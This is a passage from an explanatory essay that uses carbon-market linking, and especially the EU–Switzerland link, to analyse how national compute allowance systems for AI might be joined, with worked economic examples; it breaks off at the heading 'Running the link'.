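# Linking carbon markets as a model for joining national compute allowance systems

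## Carbon allowances, compute allowances and links

In a carbon market, or emissions trading system, a government limits the total greenhouse gas that a group of firms may emit and lets the firms trade permits to emit within that limit. The European Union opened its market in 2005. Switzerland, California, Québec, China and South Korea also run carbon markets. Some of these governments have linked their markets, so that a firm in one can meet its obligations with permits from another. California's and Québec's markets have been linked since 2014, and the EU's and Switzerland's since 2020.

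In 2026 several writers proposed regulating artificial intelligence through a system modeled on carbon markets. A state would cap some quantity of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and firms would trade permits under the cap. Two states with such systems would then face a choice that carbon regulators have already faced, whether to keep their markets separate or join them. No compute market exists yet, so anything one can say about joining two of them has to be inferred from carbon markets, starting with what a carbon allowance is and what happens to it.

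### The life of an allowance

A carbon allowance is a tradable permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas that warms the climate as much. The cap is the total number of allowances that a government issues for a period. If the cap for a year is 100 million, the firms in the system can together emit 100 million tonnes that year, plus one tonne for each allowance they saved from earlier years.

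The government can auction the allowances or give them away. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, name the EU, China, California and South Korea as systems with free allocation, though the EU and California also auction a large share. Governments give away something valuable because they fear carbon leakage: a firm that must pay for every tonne may move its plant to a country with laxer rules. One way to divide up the free allowances is grandfathering, in which firm $i$ receives a fraction $\gamma$ of its historical emissions $H_i$:

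$$A_i = \gamma \times H_i$$

The more common way is benchmarking. The firm's output $O_i$ (tonnes of steel, say) is multiplied by a benchmark $B$, the emissions that the regulator regards as reasonable per unit of output, and by an assistance factor $C_i$, which the regulator can raise for firms that might leave or lower as a penalty:

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i$$

Suppose a steelworks makes a million tonnes of steel a year, the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the assistance factor is 1. (The numbers are invented.) The steelworks receives 1.5 million allowances. If it emits 1.8 tonnes per tonne of steel, it is 300,000 allowances short and must cut its emissions or buy more allowances.

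The steelworks buys 300,000 allowances, perhaps from a cement maker with a surplus. Allowances exist only as entries in a registry, the official electronic record of who holds them, so the sale moves 300,000 from the cement maker's account to the steelworks'.

After the year ends, the steelworks reports its emissions and an independent verifier checks the report. The firm then surrenders (hands back) to the regulator one allowance for each tonne it emitted, and nobody can use those allowances again. An allowance is worth money only because a regulator will accept it for this purpose. In the EU, the deadline for surrender is 30 September of the following year, and a firm that falls short pays a penalty of €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances.

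Firms can usually bank allowances they do not need, which means keeping them to surrender in a later period. Banking rewards early cuts but also lets an early surplus remain in the market for years. The EU began with such a surplus. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* recounts that regulators issued too many permits, the price crashed and critics declared the experiment dead before regulators tightened the cap. Governments now commonly add price controls, rules that limit the allowance price or adjust supply. An auction may have a floor price below which the government will not sell. A reserve may absorb allowances when too many are in circulation and release them when they become scarce.

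### Links, and arrangements that resemble them

A link is an arrangement under which one system accepts another system's allowances for surrender. If our steelworks were in a country whose system was linked to Switzerland's, it could cover part of its emissions with Swiss allowances. Each government keeps its own cap, regulator and law, but it can no longer be certain that the firms on its territory will emit no more than its cap allows, since they can import allowances.

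Links vary in how open they are. Under mutual recognition, each of two systems accepts the other's allowances as equal to its own. In a one-way link, firms in system A may surrender allowances from B, but B's regulator does not accept allowances from A. A restricted link limits the number of foreign allowances that a firm may surrender, or counts them at a rate other than one to one, so that a firm might need two foreign allowances to cover one tonne. The partners may also accept dynamic alignment, a duty for each to update its rules as the other's change. Unlinking covers both ending or suspending a link and the difficult question of what happens to the foreign allowances that firms already hold.

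The EU's carbon market is a single system covering many countries, rather than a link between separate systems. Its member states, together with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, share one cap and one registry. A German firm that buys an allowance from a Spanish firm gets the same instrument it would have got at home, so no regulator has to decide whether to recognise it. This required shared law and courts to apply it, which separate states considering joining their compute markets would presumably lack.

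Trade in national quotas is different again, because neither country needs a domestic market. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, industrialised countries held national emission quotas, and a government that stayed under its quota could sell the remainder to one that did not. The seller and buyer can both be treasuries, and the purchase counts towards a treaty target.

Governments can also accept one another's audits without accepting one another's permits. A regulator might accept another country's safety inspection of a firm instead of requiring its own, but still require the firm to hold domestic allowances for all its activity. This lowers the cost of compliance but does not transfer any part of a cap between countries. Audits are as far as existing compute proposals go towards explicit cooperation between markets.

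### What the compute proposals would cap

The proposals share the idea of a compute allowance system, a national scheme that caps the computation used for AI and lets firms trade permits under the cap. The natural counterpart of the tonne in carbon markets is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a chip and the usual unit for measuring training computation. The three 2026 proposals that describe a market in any detail each cap something different, and only one clearly caps a count of FLOPs.

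Bornstein and Bedi want to cap inference, the computation that a finished model performs when it answers users. They would not cap training, because they fear that a blanket limit would be unrealistic and would damage research. They are concerned about energy use and the dominance of a few large firms. They estimate that OpenAI's inference takes around 10^27 FLOPs a year, based on 2.5 billion prompts a day. Companies above some level of FLOP use would receive free "AI Allowances" each year, which they could trade or bank, and would face harsh penalties for using more than they hold. The allowances come in units of power, such as one megawatt, so a company that needs fewer watts per FLOP can do more computation with the same allocation.

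To show that this would reduce computation, Bornstein and Bedi model a firm that gains from using more FLOPs, at a diminishing rate, and pays a cost $a$ for each one. Without a permit market it chooses $x$, its number of FLOPs, to maximise $-x^{-k} - ax$, where $k$ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the gains fade. The best choice is

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

Now let permission to use a FLOP trade at price $b$. Every FLOP the firm uses is one whose permit it cannot sell, or must buy, so its cost per FLOP is in effect $a + b$ and the best choice falls to

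$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

With $k = 1$ and both $a$ and $b$ at 0.01, use drops from 10 units to about 7.1. The algebra is right, but the result doesn't depend on the firm's allocation, which determines only whether the firm buys or sells allowances. The whole reduction comes from the price $b$, which the model takes as given. If the regulator issued too many allowances, both the price and the reduction would fall towards zero, which is roughly what happened in the early years of the EU's carbon market.

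The allocation rule has a related weakness. Bornstein and Bedi borrow the benchmarking formula, with the firm's own FLOPs as its output $O_i$ and watts per FLOP as the benchmark $B$. If the firm's actual efficiency is $E_i$ watts per FLOP, the FLOPs it may run come to

$$F_i = O_i \times C_i \times \frac{B}{E_i}$$

A firm as efficient as the benchmark, with an assistance factor of 1, may therefore run as many FLOPs as it already does, and a firm that grows will receive larger allocations later. Bornstein and Bedi expect total FLOPs to fall because the benchmark tightens every year. But if firms improve in step with the benchmark, the ratio $B/E_i$ stays the same and total FLOPs do not fall. The EU avoids this problem in its carbon market by fixing the total first and scaling benchmarked allocations down when they add up to too much. The AI version has no such step, so it looks more like what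 Bornstein and Bedi class as a credit programme, in which the total can rise as the industry grows, than like a cap.

Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum, would instead cap training, for safety reasons. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then limit the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits in units of compute. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the scope for misuse, and their findings would set a risk multiplier on the number of permits required. If one developer's multiplier were 0.8 and another's 1.5 (again invented numbers), then for the same run of 10^26 FLOPs the first would need permits for 0.8 × 10^26 and the second for 1.5 × 10^26, so safety work would save developers money. Because the cap limits risk-weighted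 compute, the industry could perform more computation than the face value of the permits if every developer earned a multiplier below 1.

The third proposal is part of Plan A, a scenario that Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the passage on permits. Countries cap their total production of robots and compute, and companies obtain permits to build either. The permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". The state pays the revenue to the population as a "Citizen's Dividend".

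Plan A limits the manufacture of hardware, and a firm that has bought a permit and built a chip owes nothing more under this scheme for running it. Separate rules govern what may happen inside the data centre. The caps are loose by ordinary standards. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario on the forum LessWrong, quotes a ceiling of fourfold growth a year and an American cap for 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, a measure that counts chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100 data-centre processor. A 2025 Epoch AI estimate put the world's total at about 20 million frontier AI chips. Even so, permits become the scarcest input in the scenario, at about $200,000 per robot, which the reviewer thinks is too low. The caps would not cover ordinary consumer chips at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance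 State*, Plan A holds cap-and-trade for those chips in reserve, in case their production approaches twice its current level.

### Who would issue the permits, and whether they could cross a border

Two of the proposals do not specify whether a national or an international body would issue the allowances. Bornstein and Bedi refer only to "a governing body" and Christoph to "a regulator". Either scheme could operate within one country, so two countries with such schemes could conceivably link them. In Plan A, governments agree on the caps, which apply country by country. Growiec and colleagues describe the permits as state-issued. They regard their scheme as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a universal basic income, except that firms have to pay before they build, which makes evasion harder.

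None of the three describes trading permits between national systems. Bornstein and Bedi expect "AI leakage", in which companies relocate to escape the cost of allowances, and would make allowances free to counter it. Linking could also reduce leakage, since a firm gains less from moving between two states where allowances cost the same, but they do not consider linking. Christoph comes closer, suggesting that coalitions of countries could agree on mutual recognition of audits and that auction revenue could pay for audit capacity in countries without it. But this recognition would apply to audits, and a developer with a recognised audit would presumably still buy its permits from the regulator at home.

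Plan A is the least clear on this point. Permits "can be freely traded" between companies, but the passage does not specify whether a permit issued under the American cap could authorise a chip that counts against the Chinese one. The rest of the scenario suggests that the two governments would restrict such trade, if they allowed it at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that uncontrolled growth could set off a new arms race, because if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would be about nine times larger after ten years. The LessWrong reviewer expects the balance between the two countries' robot caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because equal caps per head would cut into China's lead and the United States would object to caps based on existing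 numbers. If the governments bargained over the ratio between the caps, unrestricted trade would allow companies to undo it by buying permits from the other side. This reading is a guess about a fictional treaty, but any two rivals with compute caps would face the same difficulty.

### Treaties that set thresholds and allow no trade

Most detailed proposals for international control of AI do not include a market. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOPs would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster of chips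 more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The ban would cover training runs of a size already used for existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOPs to train.

A limit of this kind applies to each run separately, so a developer who stops at 10^23 FLOPs can't sell the unused nine-tenths of the limit for someone else to add to theirs. Scher and colleagues would not want such trades, because they think one run above the line could be fatal and restraint elsewhere would not make up for it. A carbon regulator, by contrast, doesn't care whether one plant emits a thousand tonnes or ten plants emit a hundred each. Anyone who proposes tradable compute has to believe something similar about compute, at least within the range that the permits cover.

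Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the enforcement measures in eight sets of treaty proposals, including Scher and colleagues'. Their tables list approval by an authority before training in four of the eight, caps on chip production in two, and tradable permits in none. The comparison deals with verification and enforcement, so it might have left out a rule for dividing up a quota, but it does include production caps, which Plan A would make tradable. The two approaches can also coexist, as in Plan A, which combines a market in permits to build with a ceiling on AI capabilities that both governments raise in step.

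### The state of adoption in October 2026

As of 7 October 2026, no country is known to have a compute allowance system in force. In their survey of redistributive policies, dated 15 September 2026, Growiec and colleagues discuss compute permits only as a proposal, which they attribute to Larsen and colleagues.

Compute allowance systems are easy to confuse with two things that already exist, legal thresholds based on FLOP counts and the private market in computing time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26. These thresholds trigger duties for the developer of a single model, but they do not limit total compute or give firms anything to trade. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The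 First GPU Auction Market* describes the private market, reporting on OneChronos, a company that is developing auctions for compute, and on the cloud firms that already rent out processors on demand. Their customers buy the use of a machine. Under a compute allowance system, they would also need the state's permission, much as a power station has to buy both coal and carbon allowances.

The lack of a working example is less surprising given how seldom governments use tradable permits. In *Regulatory Trading*, Weisbach (2023) finds only isolated cases outside environmental and natural-resource law, such as taxi licences, airport landing slots, liquor licences and development rights for land. Writers have proposed trading in other fields, but governments have adopted few if any of the proposals.

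## The economic case for linking and the premises it needs

When two governments cap the same thing separately, their allowances will almost always trade at different prices. The price of an allowance shows what the last permitted unit is worth to the firm that uses it, so a price gap means that some units would be worth more across the border. Linking lets firms trade until the gap closes. Jaffe, Ranson and Stavins (2009) describe how this works for carbon in *Linking Tradable Permit Systems*. Firms in the higher-priced system buy allowances from the lower-priced one, which lowers the first price and raises the second until they meet. Emissions rise in the higher-priced system and fall by the same amount in the other.

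### Two states trade compute

Suppose that states A and B each have a compute allowance system, and that one allowance permits the same amount of computation in both. (All the numbers are invented.) When firms in a state use $q$ units, the last unit is worth

$$P_A = 200 - 2q_A, \qquad P_B = 100 - 2q_B$$

State A caps compute at 60 units, so its allowances cost 80. State B caps it at 40, so its allowances cost 20. A firm in A would pay up to 80 for one more allowance, and a firm in B would sell one for anything above 20.

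When the two states link by mutual recognition, the total stays at 100 allowances. At a common price $P$, firms in A want $(200-P)/2$ units and firms in B want $(100-P)/2$, so total demand is $150 - P$. This equals 100 when the price is 50. Firms in A then use 75 units and firms in B use 25, so 15 allowances have moved from B to A.

The first of those 15 units is worth 80 to its buyer in A and the last is worth 50, and all 15 together are worth 975. The buyers pay 15 × 50 = 750, so A gains 225. Firms in B give up 15 units worth between 20 and 50 to them, or 525 in total, and receive 750, so B also gains 225. The gains are equal only because the two demand curves have the same slope.

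One can also measure the saving as a fall in the cost of the caps. Without caps, firms in A would use 100 units and firms in B would use 50. The separate caps cost A 1,600 in lost value and B 100. After the link they cost each state 625, so the total falls from 1,700 to 1,250 while total computation stays at 100 units. Green, Sterner and Wagner (2014), in *The politics of market linkage*, make the same comparison for a rich and a poor country that both cut emissions. They stress that the country with cheap cuts bears a higher cost after linking, as B does here, and comes out ahead only if the payment it receives exceeds the increase. In the example, any payment from A to B between 525 and 975 would leave both states better off.

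The total gain depends on the gap between the two starting prices. With these slopes it is

$$G = \frac{(P_A - P_B)^2}{8}$$

which is 450 for a gap of 60. If the prices had started at 65 and 35, the gap would be half as large and the gain only a quarter as large, about 113.

A one-way link can produce the same result if the system with the higher price accepts the other's allowances. If A accepted B's allowances and B refused A's, the same 15 allowances would move from B to A. If only B accepted foreign allowances, nobody would trade, because no firm in B would pay 80 for something it can buy at home for 20. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that, in general, a system that accepts another's allowances never has a higher price than the other.

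### Who loses inside each state

Each state gains overall, but some people in it lose. The table assumes that compute users buy all their allowances at the market price.

| | A, separate | A, linked | B, separate | B, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance price | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Units used | 60 | 75 | 40 | 25 |
| Net benefit to compute users | 3,600 | 5,625 | 1,600 | 625 |
| Value of the allowances the state issued | 4,800 | 3,000 | 800 | 2,000 |
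| Total | 8,400 | 8,625 | 2,400 | 2,625 |

Compute buyers in B lose 975 because the allowance price rises to two and a half times its old level. Allowance holders in A lose 1,800. If A auctions its allowances, the treasury loses this revenue, and if A gives them away, the loss falls on firms that planned to sell a surplus. This loss is eight times the state's overall gain of 225, so a government that looked only at the overall gain would badly underestimate the opposition.

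Free allocation reduces the harm to firms in B when the price rises. A firm that receives as many allowances as it uses cannot lose from the link, since it can carry on as before or sell some allowances at the higher price. A young company that receives none has to pay 50 instead of 20 for each allowance. Green and colleagues note that a link therefore creates supporters and opponents in each system, and which side prevails may depend on how well organised each is.

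The higher price in B could also drive firms out of the linked market. Jaffe and colleagues point out that linking carbon markets reduces leakage to unregulated places if the price falls in the system whose firms can move most easily, and increases it if the price rises there. If B's computing firms were more mobile than A's, some of the computation that B's cap used to limit might go to a third state with no cap.

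### When linking steadies prices

The example assumes that demand stays constant. In a real market, demand for compute would jump when a popular product came out and fall in a recession, and with a fixed cap, only the allowance price could adjust. Jaffe and colleagues expect linking to reduce these price swings because each shock is spread over a larger market, but they add that it also exposes each system to shocks from its partner.

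Doda and Taschini (2017), in *Carbon dating*, work out which effect wins. They give each of two countries a size $\psi$ and a random shock $\theta$ to the value of emitting. While the markets are separate, each country's price moves one for one with its own shock. After linking, the common price moves by the average of the two shocks, weighted by size:

$$\frac{\psi_1\theta_1 + \psi_2\theta_2}{\psi_1 + \psi_2}$$

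The price always becomes steadier for the country with the larger shocks. Let the calmer country have size 1 and shocks with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two countries' shocks. Its price becomes less steady when

$$\psi_2 > \frac{2(\sigma_1^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}$$

Linking makes the price in a stable country more volatile when its partner is large enough or volatile enough. States A and B are equal in size in the sense that their demand curves have the same slope. If independent shocks give A's price a standard deviation of 30 and B's a standard deviation of 10 before linking, the linked price has a standard deviation of about 16. Linking therefore reduces A's price swings by nearly half and increases B's by more than half.

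B may still be right to link, because every shock that pushes the two values apart creates another chance to trade, and B shares in the profit. With these shocks, the expected total gain rises from 450 to 575. In Doda and Taschini's model, this extra gain grows with the size of the countries and of their shocks, shrinks when the shocks are closely correlated, and disappears if they are identical. Setting up a link also has a fixed cost. The larger country receives the smaller share of the gain, so if the partners split this cost in proportion to their size, the larger one can lose from a link that is worthwhile for the pair.

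Doda and Taschini also applied the model to past emissions from ten countries and sectors, imagining a carbon market in each. In 9 of the 44 possible pairs, one partner's price became more volatile. A link between the EU and the United States was worth less than one between Egypt and Mexico, the two smallest of the ten, because European and American emissions are stable and tend to rise and fall together. Doda and Taschini do not present these results as precise estimates, and they assume identical technology everywhere. Doda, Quemin and Taschini (2019) modelled the power sectors of five countries and estimated the gains from linking at up to $3.26 billion a year. About half came from sharing effort, as in the basic example, and half from sharing risk.

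Risk sharing might account for a smaller share of the gains from linking in compute than in carbon. The same AI products sell in most rich countries and run on similar chips, so a surge in demand would probably reach A and B at about the same time. In an earlier paper on groups of linked systems, Doda, Quemin and Taschini (2018) find that linking lowers price volatility on average, though not necessarily for every member. A single global market gives the largest total gain, but a particular country may do better in a smaller group.

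### Why a government might turn the gain down

The calculation so far covers only the allowance market. Flachsland, Marschinski and Edenhofer (2009), in *To link or not to link*, warn that linking may leave some countries worse off because of distortions elsewhere in the economy or changes in their terms of trade, the prices of their exports relative to their imports. Suppose B exports AI services. Cheaper allowances in A let A's companies produce more of those services, the world price falls, and B could lose more on its exports than the 225 it gains from allowances.

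Green and colleagues also argue that the political obstacles to linking grow with its economic benefits, because both come from differences between the partners. In the example, A's firms send 750 to B every year. In carbon markets, such payments have been unpopular with the public. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a Kyoto Protocol scheme that let rich countries buy credits from emission-cutting projects in poorer ones, annual transfers approached $10 billion in 2006 and 2007. Most of the money went from the EU to China, and the EU later restricted the credits it would accept.

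Green and colleagues recommend starting with links between rich economies, where the transfers are small. The example suggests that the gains from such links are smaller still. When the starting prices are 65 and 35 instead of 80 and 20, the payment to B falls by half, from 750 to 375, but the gain falls by three-quarters, so each unit of gain requires twice as large a transfer. The smaller transfer makes a cautious link easier to defend, but its supporters have less benefit to cite.

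A lower price may also defeat the purpose of a domestic system. *A balance of bottom-up and top-down in linking climate policies* (Green, Sterner and Wagner, 2014) observes that the EU uses its carbon market to prepare for an economy without fossil fuels, so cheap allowances are not its main aim. Bornstein and Bedi want compute allowances to reward efficient AI. In the example, linking cuts A's reward for saving a unit of compute from 80 to 50 and raises B's from 20 to 50. The net effect on efficiency depends on where the wasteful firms are.

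Governments also link carbon markets for reasons that the example leaves out. *Why Linking EU and UK Emissions Trading Systems Is a Win–Win*, a commentary by the sustainable-development think tank IISD on the opening of negotiations, attributes much of the benefit to exempting British exporters from the EU's carbon border charge and the related emissions reporting. Linking compute allowance systems would offer no similar benefit unless states also began to charge for AI services produced under laxer foreign caps.

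### The argument for linking compute markets

The economic case rests on five premises:

1. An allowance permits the same thing in both states.
2. The harm from computation does not depend on where it takes place.
3. Linking leaves the two caps unchanged.
4. There are many buyers and sellers, and none can move the price alone.
5. The link lasts, or ends in an orderly way.

If all five hold, linking gives the same protection at a lower cost, and both states can gain.

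Linking carbon markets relies on the premise that location does not matter, which holds because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a firm emits it. The location of computation matters a great deal to a state that fears what a rival will compute. The other premises depend on institutions. *A balance of bottom-up and top-down in linking climate policies* makes equal quality of allowances a condition of a working link, and an allowance for chips or megawatts would not obviously equal one for FLOPs. The same article compares linking without agreed targets to a currency union whose members can all print money, because either government could issue extra allowances and sell them abroad. A firm also will not pay full price for a foreign allowance that its regulator might refuse next year.

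Competition differs from the other four premises because the caps can hold without it. If a single company dominates the trading, the two states can still limit computation to 100 units, but the price changes and so does who gets the gain.

### Few buyers, some of them in both states

Jaffe and colleagues say that trading leads to the cheapest way of meeting a cap only if trading costs are low and the market is "sufficiently competitive". Carbon markets have an advantage here because they can include many participants. The first phase of the EU's system covered more than 11,000 facilities in 25 countries.

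Frontier AI has far fewer participants. Bornstein and Bedi cite the cost of entry in calling the market for state-of-the-art systems an oligopoly, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among its leaders. They estimate that OpenAI would need at least 120,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing $3.6 billion, just to answer its users. Their own assumptions about the volume of prompts, the computation per prompt and the chip speed imply nearer 350,000 chips and $10 billion, though either figure would keep most companies out. To judge market power, a regulator would also need to know each leader's share of compute use, which can't be inferred from entry costs. The fixed allowance price in Bornstein and Bedi's model fits poorly with an oligopoly, because a large firm's trades would move the price.

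The number of traders would depend on what the states capped. Christoph's proposal covers only high-stakes training runs, so perhaps a handful of developers would need permits, and one large run might use up much of a period's supply. Bornstein and Bedi's proposal would cover every company that does more than a set amount of inference, including the small, efficient firms they hope will sell allowances to much larger ones.

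Jaffe and colleagues expect a link to improve liquidity, meaning that a firm can buy or sell without shifting the price much, and to weaken the market power of large traders. In the example, linking does improve liquidity. If somebody takes 10 allowances off the market, the price rises by 20 in whichever state they came from when the systems are separate, but by 10 when they are linked.

Linking reduces market power only if it brings in new firms. Suppose four equal companies do all the computing in state A and four others do all of it in state B. Each company in A has a quarter of its market before the link and less than a fifth of the joint market afterwards. If the same four companies instead operate in both states, as several American cloud firms do in the United States and Europe, each still has a quarter of the joint market because the link has added no independent trader.

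That overlap also changes what B receives. Suppose both governments give their allowances away, so each of the four companies holds 15 from A and 10 from B. After the link, each company wants to run 18.75 units in A and 6.25 in B, a total of 25, which its existing allowances already cover. It therefore shifts 3.75 units of computation from B to A without trading with anyone. Compute worth 525 leaves B, and the payment of 750 that made up for it in the earlier calculation becomes entries in the companies' internal accounts. The total gain is still 450, but B's share depends on who owns the companies and where they pay tax. There may also be no observable market price. B could protect itself by auctioning its allowances, provided the four companies bid against one another.

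Where the companies in the two states are different, a few large buyers can still hold the price down. Suppose that the companies in A keep all of A's allowances for their own use and buy extra ones from many small sellers in B. A lone buyer knows that each additional allowance raises the price of all the others it buys. To obtain $n$ allowances it has to pay $20 + 2n$ for each, so one more adds about $20 + 4n$ to its bill. It stops when that equals the value of the last unit, $80 - 2n$, which happens at 10 allowances instead of 15. With $m$ equal buyers who each decide independently, the number that moves is

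$$n = \frac{30m}{2m+1}$$

| Buyers in A | Allowances moved | Price paid | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 40 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Two | 12 | 44 | 288 | 144 | 432 |
| Four | 13.3 | 46.7 | 267 | 178 | 444 |
| Very many | 15 | 50 | 225 | 225 | 450 |

Most of the total gain remains with a single buyer, and nearly all of it remains with four. In both cases, however, gains shift from B to A. A lone seller in B facing many buyers in A would shift them the other way. A small number of buyers or sellers is therefore, by itself, a weak objection to the efficiency of a compute link, but a stronger objection to the claim that both sides will share its benefits fairly. The four-buyer result also assumes that the companies act independently. If they coordinated their purchases, they would get the same terms as a single buyer.

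A bigger worry is that the traders would be rivals. A steelworks does not compete for customers with the cement maker that sells it carbon allowances, but AI developers compete with one another and cannot compute without allowances. A rich company might buy allowances to keep them from a competitor, or refuse to sell its surplus at any ordinary price. In the two-state example, raising the price in B by 20 means buying up 10 allowances for about 300 before the link, and 20 allowances for about 1,200 after it. Linking makes this four times as expensive, but the purchase then raises the price in both states. A company in A that hoards B's allowances can also bank them and later surrender them at home, whereas before the link they were of no use to a company with no operations in B.

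The usual way to keep one company from dominating an allowance market is to limit how many allowances it may hold. Two linked regulators would have to apply this limit jointly, because a company could stay under each national limit and still dominate the combined market. They would also have to apply penalties jointly. Bornstein and Bedi suggest giving fewer free allowances to a company that acts as a monopolist, but if only one regulator did so, the company could make up the shortfall with free allowances from the other.

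## Mutual recognition in the EU–Switzerland link

A binding agreement has linked the EU and Swiss carbon markets since 1 January 2020. The Swiss government's *Linking of emissions trading schemes* (2019) describes it as the world's first such link between countries (California and Québec linked their markets earlier). Each side kept its own law and agreed to accept allowances issued under the other's. Under this arrangement, known as mutual recognition, the partners give up less control than they would in a single shared system such as the EU's own.

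### From mandate to working link

The process took nine years. The Council of the EU, in which the member governments meet, authorised the European Commission to open negotiations on 17 December 2010. The negotiators finished in January 2016, and the two sides signed the treaty in Bern on 23 November 2017. The Council's announcement, reprinted as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Linking of Switzerland to the EU emissions trading system*, gives no reason for the five years of talks, but it attributes the wait after signature to the requirement that the Swiss system cover aviation before the treaty could take full effect.

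Before the link, the EU's market had included airlines since 2012, while Switzerland's covered only about 50 industrial plants. Flights between Frankfurt and Zurich needed no allowances because the EU had limited its rules to flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The European Commission (2025) calls the inclusion of aviation "a crucial requirement for the EU". Under the treaty, each flight belongs to the system of the place it departs from, so the EU's rules apply to a flight from Frankfurt to Zurich and Switzerland's apply to the return flight.

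Switzerland had to change its law to meet this condition. Its parliament approved the treaty and amended the country's CO2 Act on 22 March 2019, and the government amended the detailed ordinance on 13 November. The Federal Office for the Environment's *Linking the Swiss and EU emissions trading schemes* (2019) estimated that about 180 aircraft operators would have obligations in Switzerland, only about a dozen of them Swiss. It also estimated that the change would cost aviation CHF 163 million in value added by 2030, but that lower long-term carbon costs for industry would raise national income by CHF 320 million.

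The EU and Switzerland could exchange their ratifications only when both considered every condition met, and the treaty would then take effect on the following 1 January. They ratified in December 2019, so a delay of a few weeks would have postponed the link by a year.

When the link took effect, firms could not yet move allowances between the EU and Swiss registries. Enerdata's *EU and Swiss ETS linking will start in September 2020* reports that the transfer system was due to open in May 2020 but was delayed by the pandemic. *Swiss linking*, a notice from the Czech market operator OTE, gives the opening date as 21 September. The wait probably did little harm, since firms did not have to surrender allowances for 2020 until April 2021.

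### Recognising a result

The core provision of the *Agreement between the European Union and the Swiss Confederation on the linking* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) is Article 4(1), which requires that an allowance valid for compliance in one system also count in the other.

Suppose a Swiss cement works surrenders 1,000 allowances that it bought from a German steelmaker. The Swiss regulator checks that the allowances are valid and accepts them, without asking how Germany distributed its allowances or whether the steelmaker reported its emissions honestly. Countries treat foreign driving licences in much the same way. The police do not retest the driver, but the government will at some point have examined the foreign test.

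The Swiss government concludes that Switzerland "will not therefore be adopting any EU law", which is true only in form. The Swiss parliament had to rewrite Swiss law before the EU would recognise its results, and the treaty requires Swiss aviation rules to reflect the EU's principles on coverage, cap and allocation. A country that links its system to another's can therefore keep its own statute but have little say over parts of its content.

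Two smaller rules support mutual recognition. If one system restricts the use of a kind of allowance, the other may apply the same restriction. In 2020, for example, industrial plants on either side could not use allowances issued for aviation. Every allowance also keeps a country code in its serial number, so regulators and holders can tell who issued it.

Annex I of the treaty lists the "essential criteria" for judging whether each side's system is good enough for the other to recognise. EU law allows a link only with a system that is mandatory, has an absolute cap and is compatible with the EU's. The treaty does not define "compatible", but according to the European Commission's *FAQs on Swiss Linking*, a system is compatible if and only if it meets the essential criteria.

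For most criteria, the annex cites EU legislation in one column and Swiss legislation in the other. Each side's rules must stay at least as strict as the legislation cited for it. The criteria cover the industries and gases included, the cap, free allocation, penalties, monitoring of emissions and independent verification. They also limit the use of credits from projects abroad, since a partner that accepted cheap credits without limit would weaken the joint cap.

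This format lets the two systems keep different rules. A firm that surrenders too few allowances pays CHF 125 per tonne in Switzerland and €100 in the EU. According to the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), when the link began Switzerland did not adopt the EU's Market Stability Reserve, which absorbs surplus allowances. By 2025, Swiss law had its own method of cutting auction volumes when too many allowances were in circulation. The EU also applies its securities-market legislation to allowance trading, while Swiss law does not class allowances as securities but does regulate derivatives based on them.

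The cap leaves less room for the two systems to differ. The EU reduced its cap by 2.2 per cent a year from 2021 to 2023 and by 4.3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, a total of 15.2 per cent. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), a draft revision of the criteria, records a Swiss reduction of 6.4 per cent in 2025, chosen to reach the same total. These figures are consistent with Switzerland having stayed at 2.2 per cent a year through 2024 and then caught up in one step. If so, the 2025 reduction corrected the level of the cap but did not withdraw the extra allowances, perhaps 100,000, issued in 2024.

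The annex has also lagged behind changes in the two systems. The version in force when the link began covered industrial plants only until the end of 2020, because Switzerland had not yet passed its climate law for the next period. Both systems entered that period in January 2021, and Lexaris' *Decision No 1/2023 of the Joint Committee* shows that the partners were still revising the criteria to reflect it two years later. The Commission had said in advance that a late update would not affect the link's operation. That may have been true for two systems that were already similar, but for a time the formal test of compatibility referred to rules that no longer applied.

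### Running the link

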